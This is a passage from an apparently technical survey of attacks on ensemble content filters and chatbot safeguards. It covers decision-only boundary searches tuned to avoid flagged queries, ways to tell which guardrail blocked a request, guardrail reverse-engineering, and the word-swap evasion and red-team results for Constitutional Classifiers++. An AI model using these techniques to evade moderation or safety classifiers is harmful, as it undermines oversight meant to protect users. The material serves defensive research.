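When the attacker knew every network, the altered images fooled them all, so drawing a new team for each query made no difference, as the unanimity argument predicts. When the attacker knew only three of the six, drawing a new team helped, presumably because it often included networks the attacker hadn't prepared for. These tests left out the part of XEnsemble that cleans up images before classification, which Wei and Liu expect would make the attack harder.

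Spam filtering offers some early evidence for text. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) reports a preliminary test on 2,000 emails, in which the researchers trained several classifiers, each on a random subset of the features, and switched between them at random. This filter was 86.8% accurate under attack, compared with 66.1% for a single classifier. The two filters differ in their classifiers as well as in how uncertain the attacker is, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy.

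Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, tried to make secret members safer by training them so that attacks would not transfer between them. They penalised each network whenever a step along another network's gradient increased its error. The operator would then deploy the networks separately, so that an attacker who obtained one copy would learn little about the others. On CIFAR-10, attacks transferred much less between these networks than between those trained with an earlier diversity method. Anyone who had one of the networks could still fool it easily, and an attacker who collected several could optimise against them together.

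Keeping an ensemble's members secret protects it less if the attacker can guess what they resemble. In *EvoHarmBench*, rewrites tuned against one text moderator often got past others too. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack designed without access to the target pipeline of language-model safeguards succeeded 33% of the time in a transfer test.

### Rules that abstain or distrust agreement

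Some ensembles can reject an input instead of classifying it, so an attack can fail even when every member gets the input wrong. *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020) tested a classifier of handwritten digits that combines specialists and rejects any image on which its confidence is below 0.5. The attacker knew the design but not the parameters, and altered 100 digits to fool a similar ensemble of 20 specialists and one generalist. The target rejected 74 and accepted 26, some so distorted that they could mislead a person. In an earlier experiment by He et al., attackers with full access to an ensemble of the same type succeeded on every digit they tried. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but the 2020 test again hid the members' parameters, not the aggregation rule.

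Abstaining when the members disagree is less useful for moderation than for labelling photographs. XEnsemble rejects an image if no label gets more than half of the votes. With ten labels this can easily happen, because three fooled networks may choose three different wrong answers. In a filter with an odd number of members and two possible votes, one side always has a majority, so the same test would never reject anything. An operator could demand a larger majority, but would then have to decide what to do with harmless comments that split the vote. One version of XEnsemble flagged 13.5% of ImageNet photographs even without an attack.

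A filter could also treat unusually strong agreement as suspicious, for example by blocking a comment when all five scores are almost identical and close to zero. This check would have to use the exact scores, because most harmless comments also get five votes to allow them. It might work, but since it can block a comment, it is in effect a sixth member. The unanimity argument then applies to all six members, and an input that fools them all will pass. Any benefit from secrecy comes from the attacker not knowing how the check works, so this is another case of a secret member.

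### A secret output code

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, propose an ensemble whose secret works more like a cryptographic key. It uses output codes, described earlier, with randomly chosen codewords. The attacker knows the training data and the training method but not the code. The operator builds and uses the ensemble in four steps:

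1. Give each of the N classes a random codeword of M bits.
2. For each position in the codewords, train one member to separate the classes that have a 1 there from the classes that have a 0.
3. For a new input, collect the M members' outputs and find the closest codeword.
4. Return the matching class if fewer than rM outputs disagree with its codeword, and abstain otherwise.

Suppose there are ten classes of photographs and the attacker wants the system to label a horse as a ship. Some members put horses and ships in opposite groups, and the attacker has to change the outputs of most of these. But the other eight classes also fall into the two groups at random, in one of 2⁸ = 256 ways, and each gives the member a somewhat different task to learn.

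Abstention makes the attack even harder. With M = 100 and r = 0.1, two random codewords differ in about 50 positions. To get the label "ship", the outputs must differ from the ship's codeword in fewer than 10 positions. If all the outputs were correct for the original photograph, the attacker must flip more than 40 of those 50. Flipping 25 would leave the outputs far from both codewords, and the system would abstain.

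### The security assumption and the theorem

Shi, Hsu and Bishop's proof rests on an assumption about individual members of the ensemble. The assumption covers members that put a photograph's original class and the target class in opposite groups. For a given photograph, target class and permitted change to the photograph, δ is the share of random groupings of the other classes under which the change fails to flip such a member's output. They assume that no permitted change works for nearly all groupings. More exactly, for any constant c > 0, δ is at least 1/Nᶜ once the number of classes N is large enough. They don't prove this assumption, but it is easier to test than the security of the whole ensemble.

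The theorem shows how many members turn this modest failure rate into strong protection. At any position, the original and target classes have the same bit with probability ½, in which case the attacker needs no change. Otherwise the attacker has to flip the member, which works with probability at most 1 − δ. The output therefore matches the target's codeword with probability at most

½ + ½ · (1 − δ) = 1 − δ/2

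Over M positions, the attacker should expect at least δM/2 mismatches, but can afford fewer than rM. If r is smaller than δ/2, success requires unusual luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent outcomes strays from its average, bounds the probability of success ε:

ε < exp(−2M(δ/2 − r)²)

With δ = 0.4 and r = 0.1, the bound is 13.5% for 100 members and 0.005% for 500. The bound is very sensitive to δ, and lowering δ to 0.25 raises it to 54% for 500 members. These figures are for one target class. An attacker who would accept any wrong label has N − 1 targets, which can multiply the bound by up to N − 1.

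The theorem also allows the attacker one round of queries, all chosen before any answer comes back. A single member affects the ensemble's answer only when the other outputs lie exactly at the edge between a class and abstention. By the proof's estimate, this is so rare that the attacker learns almost nothing about any one member. With ten classes, M = 100 and r = 0.1, the chance that any of the answers to a million such queries depends on a particular member is below one in a million. The proof doesn't cover a second round, in which the attacker could choose queries based on the earlier answers.

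### How the secret code performed

Shi, Hsu and Bishop tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 by training 40 random members. They altered images to fool an ordinary ten-class network, with a bound of 8/255, and measured how often these images also flipped the members' outputs. For most pairs of classes, enough members resisted for the assumption to look reasonable. However, many images altered so that the network classified them as frogs flipped the members too reliably. The researchers suspect that frogs are so distinct from the other nine classes that a member learns to detect them whatever group they are in.

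They then attacked whole ensembles on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which the proof doesn't cover, using substitute models trained over ten rounds of queries. Accuracy under attack was good when r was small, counting abstentions as correct. But the attack was weak, since it took a single gradient step on a simple two-layer substitute. The substitute also learned from a version of the ensemble that never abstained. The re-tests of ADP and CrossMax showed how far robust accuracy can fall under a stronger attack.

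The setting r must be larger than the members' normal error rate, or the system will abstain on too many unaltered images, but smaller than δ/2 for the bound to apply. Adversarial training tends to raise the normal error rate, so the operator must choose a larger r and accept a weaker guarantee.

### Why an allow-or-block filter can't use it

This scheme keeps secret how it groups the N − 2 classes other than the original and the target. A filter that only allows or blocks has two classes, so it has no other classes to group. As in any output code with two labels, every useful member predicts either the label or its opposite. If the operator trains all the members with the same fixed procedure, they are the same classifier, except that some may have the labels reversed, and an input that fools one fools them all. In the theorem's terms, δ can be zero, and then no positive r is less than δ/2.

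A filter with more labels can hide its grouping among a few possibilities. With "allowed", "insult", "threat" and "spam", any pair leaves two other classes, so there are four possible groupings. An attacker could train a substitute for each and look for a comment that fools all four. The theorem relies on an assumption about large numbers of classes, so it offers little support for a filter with four. The scheme also gives each item a single class, but a real comment can be both an insult and a threat.

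### Hiding the features instead

In *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection*, Chen, Tondi and colleagues (2018) studied two-label detectors that judge whether someone has altered a photograph with certain editing tools. Their detector uses k features, secretly chosen at random from a set of n. The attacker knows everything except which features were chosen but can't query the detector, so the attacker targets a version that uses all n.

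For independent features with equal variance, they derived how the attack affects the secret detector. Let z measure how well the full detector separates the two kinds of image, and η the share of its signal that the selected features carry. The attacker moves an image's features towards the full detector's boundary by α times the distance needed to reach it. The secret detector's separation then becomes

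z_att = z · η(1 − α) / √(η + α²η² − 2αη²)

The table shows the share of manipulated images that the detector misses, calculated with this formula for 300 equally informative features and z = 4.

| Features used | No attack | Attack with α = 1.2 | Attack with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.003% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 150 | 0.2% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 10% | 60% | 90% |

Under these assumptions, secrecy gives limited protection and adds many ordinary errors, and an attacker can overcome most of the protection by changing the input more. In simulations with correlated features, Chen and colleagues found that secrecy worked better. The most direct path across the full detector's boundary is then a poor path across the boundary of the detector with fewer features, so a larger change helps the attacker much less. They report that their real detectors also became considerably harder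 to fool, with a negligible loss of accuracy on unattacked images.

*Effectiveness of random deep feature selection for securing image manipulation detectors* (2019) extends the method to neural networks by using a secret selection of a network's internal features. The paper's attacker doesn't know the defence exists and attacks the original network, which is the easiest case for the defender. A comment filter could hide its selection of text features in the same way, but an attacker might remove every recognisable insult, which would defeat any selection that relies on such words.

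## What can an attacker learn by querying, and at what cost?

An attacker who sees only whether a filter allows or blocks each submission can still find inputs that get through, without knowing which models the filter combines or how it combines their outputs. The main drawback for the attacker is usually the flagged queries, the submissions that the filter blocks along the way. Researchers have measured how many queries get flagged almost entirely on image classifiers, including one commercial detector of sexual images.

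### One boundary to search

An ensemble either allows or blocks each input, so an attacker can treat it as one classifier and submit inputs to search for the boundary between those it allows and those it blocks. Hiding the ensemble's members or the rule that combines their outputs doesn't prevent this, because the attacker needs to see only the final decisions.

The search also reveals information about individual members. Suppose a majority vote of three members blocks one image and allows another that is almost identical. Usually only one member changed its vote, because two members' thresholds rarely fall in exactly the same place. The ensemble's boundary near these images is therefore that member's boundary. An attacker who tests which small changes turn a block into an allow is estimating the direction of that member's gradient, without knowing which member it is.

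A decision-only search follows the real boundary, so it avoids the errors a poor surrogate loss can cause. In tests by Devvrit and colleagues, the decision-only attack RayS was more effective against a three-network vote than AutoAttack on the summed logits, though less effective than the best attacks with full access. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) tested another decision-only attack on three image defences, one of which takes a majority vote over many points near the input. With enough queries, the attack matched or beat leading white-box attacks on all three.

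### How a boundary search works

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, describe an outline that most decision-only attacks on images share. The attacker starts with a violating image that the filter blocks and a different image that it allows, and then repeats three steps:

1. Find the boundary on the line between the two images. The attacker submits a blend halfway between them, keeps the half of the line on which the decision changes, and halves it again. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance.
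2. Look for a better direction. Many attacks make small random changes to the image at the boundary and use the decisions to estimate which way the boundary faces.
3. Move in that direction to a new allowed image that is closer to the violating one.

The allowed image gradually comes to resemble the violating one. An early attack of this kind needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, and later ones needed roughly 10 to 1,000 times fewer.

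This method doesn't carry over directly to comments, because no sentence lies halfway between two others. An attacker can still try edits one at a time, but gets no sign of progress until an edit crosses the boundary.

### When the answers are noisy or missing

Halving the line to find the boundary works only if every answer is correct, because one wrong answer makes the attacker discard the half that contains the boundary. If 1 answer in 20 is wrong, a ten-step search has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. *PopSkipJump* (2021) found that changing 1 answer in 20 at random was enough to make the leading decision-only attacks fail.

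The attacker can submit each query several times and take the majority answer. Submitting it three times lowers the error rate per step from 5% to 0.7%, and the chance of at least one error in ten steps from 40% to about 7%, but triples the number of queries. *PopSkipJump* instead adapts HopSkipJump, the attack from the 2019 paper, to noisy answers. It reports that the adapted attack performs as well against randomised image defences as earlier attacks do against undefended networks.

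A filter that randomly picks one expert for each submission gives noisy answers. If it has three equally likely experts, an input that fools two of them passes two thirds of the time. If an attacker submits the same input many times, the most common answer will almost always match the experts' majority vote, which has a fixed decision boundary that the attacker can search.

Abstention should disrupt the search if the filter holds the post for a human reviewer, because the attacker may wait hours for an answer that reflects the reviewer's judgement instead of the filter's. If the filter treats an abstention as a block, the allowed region shrinks, but the attacker can search its boundary as before. The security proof for the secret output code doesn't rule out this search, because it covers only one round of queries.

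### What a blocked query costs

Researchers used to compare decision-only attacks by their total number of queries. Debenedetti and his co-authors argue that this ignores the attacker's main expense, and propose the formula

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here Q_total is the total number of queries, c₀ the base cost of a query, Q_flagged the number of flagged queries and c_flagged the penalty for each flagged query. A query counts as flagged if the filter blocks it, whatever the content actually shows, so a wrongly blocked photo of a puppy counts and a disguised violation that passes does not.

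If each query has a base cost of 0.001 and each flagged query adds a penalty of 1, an attack with 10,000 queries, half of them flagged, costs 10 + 5,000 = 5,010. An attack with 200,000 queries, 300 of them flagged, costs 200 + 300 = 500, about a tenth as much despite using twenty times as many queries. The second attack is cheaper whenever the penalty is more than about 40 times the base cost.

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated real penalties from the rules that platforms published in 2023. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users put 1,000 photos in an album. X allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts for "repeated violations", which the researchers took to mean five to ten. They concluded that a flagged query is roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as damaging to an attacker as an ordinary one. This is an educated guess, since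 they didn't test how platforms respond to an attack.

The existing attacks made many flagged queries. The table shows the median number of queries each attack needed to fool an ImageNet photograph classifier with a small change to the image. ImageNet has no forbidden content, so the experimenters counted a query as flagged if the classifier still gave the original label.

| Attack | Limit on the change | All queries | Flagged queries |
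|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | straight-line distance of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | straight-line distance of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | straight-line distance of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | straight-line distance of 10 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | 8/255 per pixel value | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | 8/255 per pixel value | 328 | 244 (74%) |

### Approaching from the allowed side

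An attacker can get fewer queries flagged by approaching the boundary in small steps from the allowed side and stopping at the first block. Debenedetti and his co-authors took the idea from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Each broken egg corresponds to a flagged query.

Suppose the line between the two images has 10,000 possible positions. Repeatedly halving the line takes about 13 queries, about half of them flagged. Moving one position at a time from the allowed side takes up to 10,000 queries, but only one is flagged. Taking up to 100 large steps and then up to 100 small ones requires at most about 200 queries, two of them flagged.

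The same trick doesn't work for random probes at the boundary, because the filter blocks about half of them at any point along it. So the researchers replaced HopSkipJump's probes with the method from OPT, which measures the distance to the boundary in many directions and can step from the allowed side each time. The table shows how these changes affected the ImageNet attacks.

| Attack | Search from the allowed side | Flagged queries | Unflagged queries |
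|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | small steps | 2.4 times fewer | 3.4 times as many |
| RayS | large, then small steps | 1.8 times fewer | 8% fewer |
| OPT | small steps | 7.3 times fewer | 352 times as many |
| OPT | large, then small steps | 4.1 times fewer | 4.6 times as many |
| HopSkipJump with OPT's method | small steps | 1.6 times fewer | 1,419 times as many |
| HopSkipJump with OPT's method | large, then small steps | 1.3 times as many | 30 times as many |

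With small steps, RayS's total rises only from 328 queries to about 390, while the number flagged falls from 244 to 103. The attack can also stop a search early, once a new direction is clearly better than the old one, and sometimes avoids a flagged query altogether.

For HopSkipJump, small steps increase the number of queries from 1,752 to more than 1.1 million but reduce flagged queries by only about 340. By the cost formula, this lowers the attacker's total cost only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. Estimates of that ratio range from 1,000 to 10,000, so it is unclear whether a real attacker would benefit.

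The team also ran both versions of RayS against a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had labelled as unsafe with high confidence. To reach a median change of 32/255 per pixel value, the original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the modified one needed 311, with 79 flagged. The changes were noticeable but did not hide what the pictures showed. The detector's developers expect customers to submit unsafe pictures, so the attack incurred no real penalties, but if each account were allowed seven violations, the modified attack would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. The study doesn't establish whether this detector combines several classifiers.

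### Counting the allowed queries as well

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that these stealthy attacks count only flagged queries against the attacker's budget. They estimate that the modified HopSkipJump attack makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X, 100 violations might use up 10 accounts. At 2,400 posts per account per day, a million posts would require about 400 accounts if the attacker opened new ones instead of waiting for the next day. The published ImageNet ratios imply a lower ratio of unflagged to flagged queries, about 1.1 million to 610. The objection still holds, since the unflagged queries would use up about 470 accounts and the flagged ones about 60.

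Their own method takes both costs into account. Let a flagged query cost c* times as much as an unflagged one. Instead of halving the line, the attacker tests the point that lies

1 / (c* + 1)

of the way along it from the allowed side. With c* = 1 this is the midpoint, and with c* = 9 it is a tenth of the way. As c* grows, the search approaches the step-by-step method. In theory, this lowers the expected cost of a search by a factor that grows like log(c* + 1). In a test with c* = 1,000, halving cost about 2.5 times as much as the new search.

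Salmani and colleagues also found a way to get fewer random probes flagged, which Debenedetti and his co-authors had thought would be difficult. They centre the probes on a point slightly inside the allowed region and correct for this shift by giving each flagged probe more weight in the estimate.

They tested their changes on ImageNet classifiers. At c* = 1,000 and a total budget of 250,000, ordinary HopSkipJump needed a median change of 22.5, measured as straight-line distance, to fool a vision transformer. The new search and probes together reduced this to 10.7. They report that the new probes alone reduced the change by about 40% at equal cost. Four attacks with these changes also beat the earlier stealthy HopSkipJump at c* = 10,000 and above, including when only flagged queries counted.

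None of these targets was a moderation filter or an ensemble. The probing method assumes the boundary is nearly flat around the current image. An ensemble that votes can have corners in its boundary where a different member becomes decisive, and the method's estimate may be less accurate there.

### When a few hundred blocks are too many

An attack that needs fewer queries than earlier ones may still be conspicuous. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert an operator. They didn't measure this, and it will depend on whether the operator can link the attacker's accounts. But the 79 violations for one picture in the commercial test would stand out on most personal accounts.

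An operator can also look for suspicious queries that the filter allowed. Eykholt and colleagues tested Blacklight, a detector that raises an alarm when an image nearly matches a recent one. On a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, it caught a white-box attack in 93 of 100 trials and a score-based attack in 87. It raised no false alarms on ordinary test sets, including one of more than 117,000 photographs of landmarks. They found that an attacker could evade the detector by submitting enough unrelated images between probes, but this requires extra queries and a good guess at how many past queries the detector stores.

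They didn't try a decision-only attack. A search in small steps from the allowed side should be especially easy for such a detector to catch, because the attacker submits long runs of almost identical images. Debenedetti and his co-authors left this kind of monitoring out of their definition of stealth.

A boundary search may not be worth the effort for disguised text, because the typographic attack got past live services on the first try more than 80% of the time. At an 80% success rate, and assuming independent attempts, an attacker expects 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 flagged queries before the first success.

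### Which component caused the block?

After a block, an attacker would like to know which member to target. The attacker can learn little about this from the decision alone, and how much depends on the voting rule. With three members under block-if-any, a block is consistent with seven of the eight possible vote patterns. If the input is allowed, no member flagged it, so the attacker knows all three votes. Under a majority vote, either decision is consistent with four patterns.

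In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading a combined result can be. They placed a text-only guard model in front of open chatbots that also accept images, sent harmful requests, and counted refusals by the guard and by the chatbot. When the guard blocks a request, a fixed message replaces the chatbot's answer, so they could separate the guard's refusals from the chatbot's exactly. The table gives counts per 100 requests.

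| What the guard model read | Blocked by the guard model | Refused by the chatbot | Guard model's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The case in the last row can't occur in a deployed system, because a deployed guard model never receives the plain request. It comes from a test that gives the guard model information the attacker had hidden.

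Two systems can look alike from the outside and need different attacks. A system with one chatbot behind the text-only guard model refused 91 of 100 requests made in images, and none of those refusals came from the guard model. When the same chatbot was behind a guard model that also reads images, the system refused all 100, and 99 of the refusals came from the guard model. An attacker who assumed that the guard model was responsible in both cases would waste every query spent on evading the text-only one.

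Outsiders can sometimes tell which component produced a response. Hackett and Garraghan (2026), cited by Zhang and colleagues, used status codes, response times and writing style to distinguish guardrail blocks from chatbot refusals with an F1 of 0.98. A comment filter offers fewer clues because it can return the same notice whichever member classifier flags the comment. Response time might still reveal whether a cascade ran its slower second stage. Services that name the violated category, as Azure's does to developers, point directly to the responsible classifier.

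An attacker may not need to identify the component. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the visible replies of commercial chat systems were enough to train a substitute that closely imitates their guardrails.

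## Which ways of combining classifiers hold up better?

Operators can combine classifiers that fail on different inputs, though they can't stop attackers from querying the filter. The best-documented recent example is a chatbot safeguard that combines a probe of the chatbot's internal state with a separate classifier. Papers from 2025 and 2026 on other ensembles and mixtures of experts also report higher accuracy under attack. Most of these papers did not attack the member classifiers separately, so the reported gains may shrink under a better attack.

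### How to tell whether members fail differently

The most direct measure is the number of violating items that every member misses. Researchers also use the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two members rank the same items. If dᵢ is the difference between the ranks that the two members give item i, and no scores are tied, the correlation over n items is

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

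The rank correlation is 1 when both members rank the items in the same order and −1 when they rank them in opposite orders. A low correlation suggests that the members respond to different signals, but it doesn't guarantee that they miss different items. The table shows two pairs of members scoring five abusive comments, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Comment | Member A | Member B | Member C | Member D |
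|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

A and B have a rank correlation of 1, but under a block-if-any rule they catch every comment, because B flags the one A misses. C and D have a correlation of 0, but both miss comment 1, so the same rule lets it through.

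When a filter averages scores, the correlation between the members' logits matters more directly. Suppose two members' logits for abusive comments vary with the same standard deviation σ and have an ordinary correlation r. Their average then varies with a standard deviation of

σ · √((1 + r)/2)

If the logits follow a bell curve centred two standard deviations above the threshold, one member alone misses 2.3% of the comments. Averaging its logits with a second member's reduces this to 2.0% if the correlation between them is 0.9, and to 1.0% if it is 0.5. A second member that mostly agrees with the first therefore adds computation but little protection.

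Text classifiers with different designs can still be fooled by the same texts. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment in which Jin and co-authors altered texts to fool a convolutional network. The same texts fooled an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in order, 84.9% of the time, and a BERT-based classifier 90.2% of the time. Even low transfer between classifiers wouldn't show that an ensemble is robust, since the ARC attack usually fooled most of the Dverge networks at once despite low transfer between them.

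### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that Anthropic developed for its Claude chatbots to detect attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguard's 2025 predecessor, Constitutional Classifiers, checked the user's prompt and the chatbot's reply with separate classifiers, added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

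When separate classifiers checked prompts and replies, a user could evade the reply classifier by telling the chatbot to swap revealing words for harmless ones. That classifier saw only the reply, so it could not decode the swapped words. Disguises of this general kind also make the chatbot less useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74% to 49% and 32%.

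The new system judges the prompt and the reply together, in a two-stage cascade:

1. While the chatbot writes its reply, a linear probe scores the exchange at every token. It uses the chatbot's activations, the internal numbers that the chatbot computes anyway.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
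3. For those exchanges, the system combines the two logits into a final score:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The probe's logit at token t is a weighted sum, z_t = W·ψ_t + b, where ψ_t lists the activations from all the chatbot's layers, and training sets W and b. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, although much of a harmful exchange can be harmless text. The team therefore averaged the logits over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position's error in proportion to exp(z̄_t/τ), where z̄_t is the averaged logit and τ is a constant. This gives the most weight to the positions that the probe scores as most harmful. Dropping either step let more attacks through.

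On an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

In the cascade, the probe alone can still prevent an exchange from reaching the second stage. Suppose the system escalates when the probe's logit is above −2 and refuses when the final score is above 0. If the probe's logit is −1 and the classifier's would be 3, the final score is 0.80 and the system refuses. If the probe's logit were −2.1 instead, the final score would be 0.20, which is still high enough for a refusal, but the system never computes it because it doesn't escalate the exchange.

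### Why the cheaper pair did better

Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information. They set every classifier, and every pair, to refuse the same 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, because any filter can catch more attacks by refusing more.

The probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching the Haiku-based classifier. Averaging the two did better than either alone. It also did better than averaging the Haiku-based classifier with another external classifier about a third of its size, even though the smaller classifier adds about a third to the computing power needed and the probe adds almost none.

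The rank correlations fit this result. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The researchers conclude that the probe picks up complementary signals. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably arises because the probe reads the chatbot's internal state while the others read the text.

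The size of the advantage is less certain. The team chose each pair's weights on the same exchanges used to report the results, which inflates every pair's results, though equal weights were close to the best for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier. The choice of attacks may also have favoured the probe. If the attackers had been working against external classifiers, the exchanges would include many that such classifiers tend to miss, while nobody had yet tried to fool the probe.

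### Red-teaming and false refusals

Paid red-teamers, people who look for ways around a safeguard, then attacked the complete system. They tried to find one method that would get it to answer all eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would. The table compares the final system with three earlier designs.

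| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

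The reduction in compute is large and easy to verify, but the gain in robustness is harder to establish from so few successful attacks. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the rate of the cascade of external classifiers, they would yield 1.7 on average, with about a 50% chance of finding one or none. The designs also guarded different chatbots, and the team changed the rewards and half the questions between campaigns.

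The final system refuses about 140 more requests per million than the cascade of external classifiers. The team measured its 0.050% refusal rate in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, a trial on live traffic in which a system's verdicts normally have no effect. The probe alone also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

No red-teamer found a method that got all eight questions answered at the required level of detail. This result from one campaign is limited evidence that no such method exists. None had been found against the cascade of external classifiers either, until experts outside the paid programme found some using automated tools and considerable effort.

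Cunningham and colleagues report no attack on the probe alone or the classifier alone. The red-teamers worked through the chatbot and had no access to its activations, which a gradient-based attack on the probe would need. An attacker could train a similar probe on an open model, but it is unknown how well attacks on that probe would transfer to the original.

This design would take more compute in a comment filter. The probe adds little compute in a chatbot because the chatbot has already computed the activations. A forum doesn't generate the comments it checks, so it would first have to run a language model over every one of them.

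### ARHOCD

ARHOCD, which Chai and colleagues built to detect hate speech, rumours and extremist content, addresses comment moderation more directly. It relies on attackers having to preserve a message's meaning. If an attacker chose the exact wording to fool a detector, other wordings with the same meaning may not fool it.

The system works in four steps:

1. An open language model, LLaMA, writes N rephrasings of the comment.
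2. Each of M detectors scores the original and every rephrasing, which gives M · (N + 1) scores.
3. A small neural network, the weight assignor, gives each score a weight, and the weights sum to 1.
4. The system adds up the weighted scores and flags the comment if the total exceeds a threshold.

A rephrasing gets less weight if the detectors give it differing scores, and a detector gets less weight if its scores vary widely from one rephrasing to the next. The weight assignor starts from these rules and learns to adjust the weights from labelled examples.

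For equal weights, Chai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the chance of a correct verdict:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − (σ₁² + … + σ_M²) / ((N + 1) · M² · δ²)

Here σₘ² is the variance of detector m's scores across wordings, and δ is the distance between the detectors' expected average score and the threshold. With three detectors, four rephrasings, a variance of 0.04 and δ = 0.2, the limit is 93%. But the formula treats the 15 scores as independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average would be about eight times as high, and the guarantee would fall to 47%. The proof also assumes that the expected average is on the correct side of the threshold, which a good attacker would try to prevent.

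The starting weighting rule can also give a high weight to a detector that is consistently wrong. For example, a detector that scores an abusive comment 0.05 in every wording gets a high weight because its scores have no variance. This could happen with abuse that contains no insulting words, if the detector fails to recognize the meaning. Training the weight assignor may correct some of these cases.

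Rephrasing can also remove evidence. Suppose a detector correctly scores a comment 0.9, but the language model softens the abuse and all four rephrasings score 0.2. The plain average of the five scores is 0.34, so the comment passes. The typographic attack would be a hard test because the language model might miss the styled phrase and leave it out of every rephrasing.

The detectors and the weight assignor train in turns on separate datasets, both of which include adversarial texts made with existing attacks. Separate data keeps the weight assignor from overrating detectors on examples they have already learned. Chai and colleagues report that ARHOCD improved accuracy under attack on all three kinds of content, against both known and new attacks. In outlining their experiments, they don't mention an attack designed around the rephrasing and weighting steps, so the improvement may not hold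 against an attacker who knows about those steps.

### Training the members under attack

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that keep the error low even after the strongest permitted change δ to each input:

min over θ of the average of max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

In an ensemble, the designer must also decide which model the training attacks should target. Attacking each expert separately strengthens only that expert, while attacking the whole mixture also trains the router.

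In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) first trained nine image classifiers, one on ordinary images, four on single-step attacks and four on multi-step attacks. They then trained all nine together with a router that gives every expert some weight, using attacks computed through the whole mixture. On CIFAR-10, the mixture was 91.2% accurate on unaltered images and 64.2% accurate under a 100-step attack with three restarts and a bound of 8/255. A single adversarially trained network was about 58% accurate under attack.

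The attack was probably too weak for this comparison to mean much. Eight undefended networks also kept 37–46% accuracy under it, whereas an attack with the same bound left ordinarily trained experts about 3% accurate in the earlier test of routed image classifiers. Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that gradient masking does not explain their results, because their gradients pass through every part of the mixture and accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger. These checks can't rule out other faults in the attack. The two researchers also did not attack the experts separately.

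A router can also make a mixture less robust than its best expert. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) replaced one block of an image network with several alternative blocks and a router. When they used a training term called switch loss to balance the experts' workload, the router sent most images to a few experts anyway, and some of those experts became more robust than the full mixture. With 4 or 16 experts, the best ones reached about 25% accuracy under attack when they handled every CIFAR-100 image alone, up to 7.5 percentage points more than the ordinary network. It is unclear from the paper whether the researchers recomputed the attack for each expert. If they reused images made against the full mixture, the single experts had an easier test.

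### A better score that hid a weaker mixture

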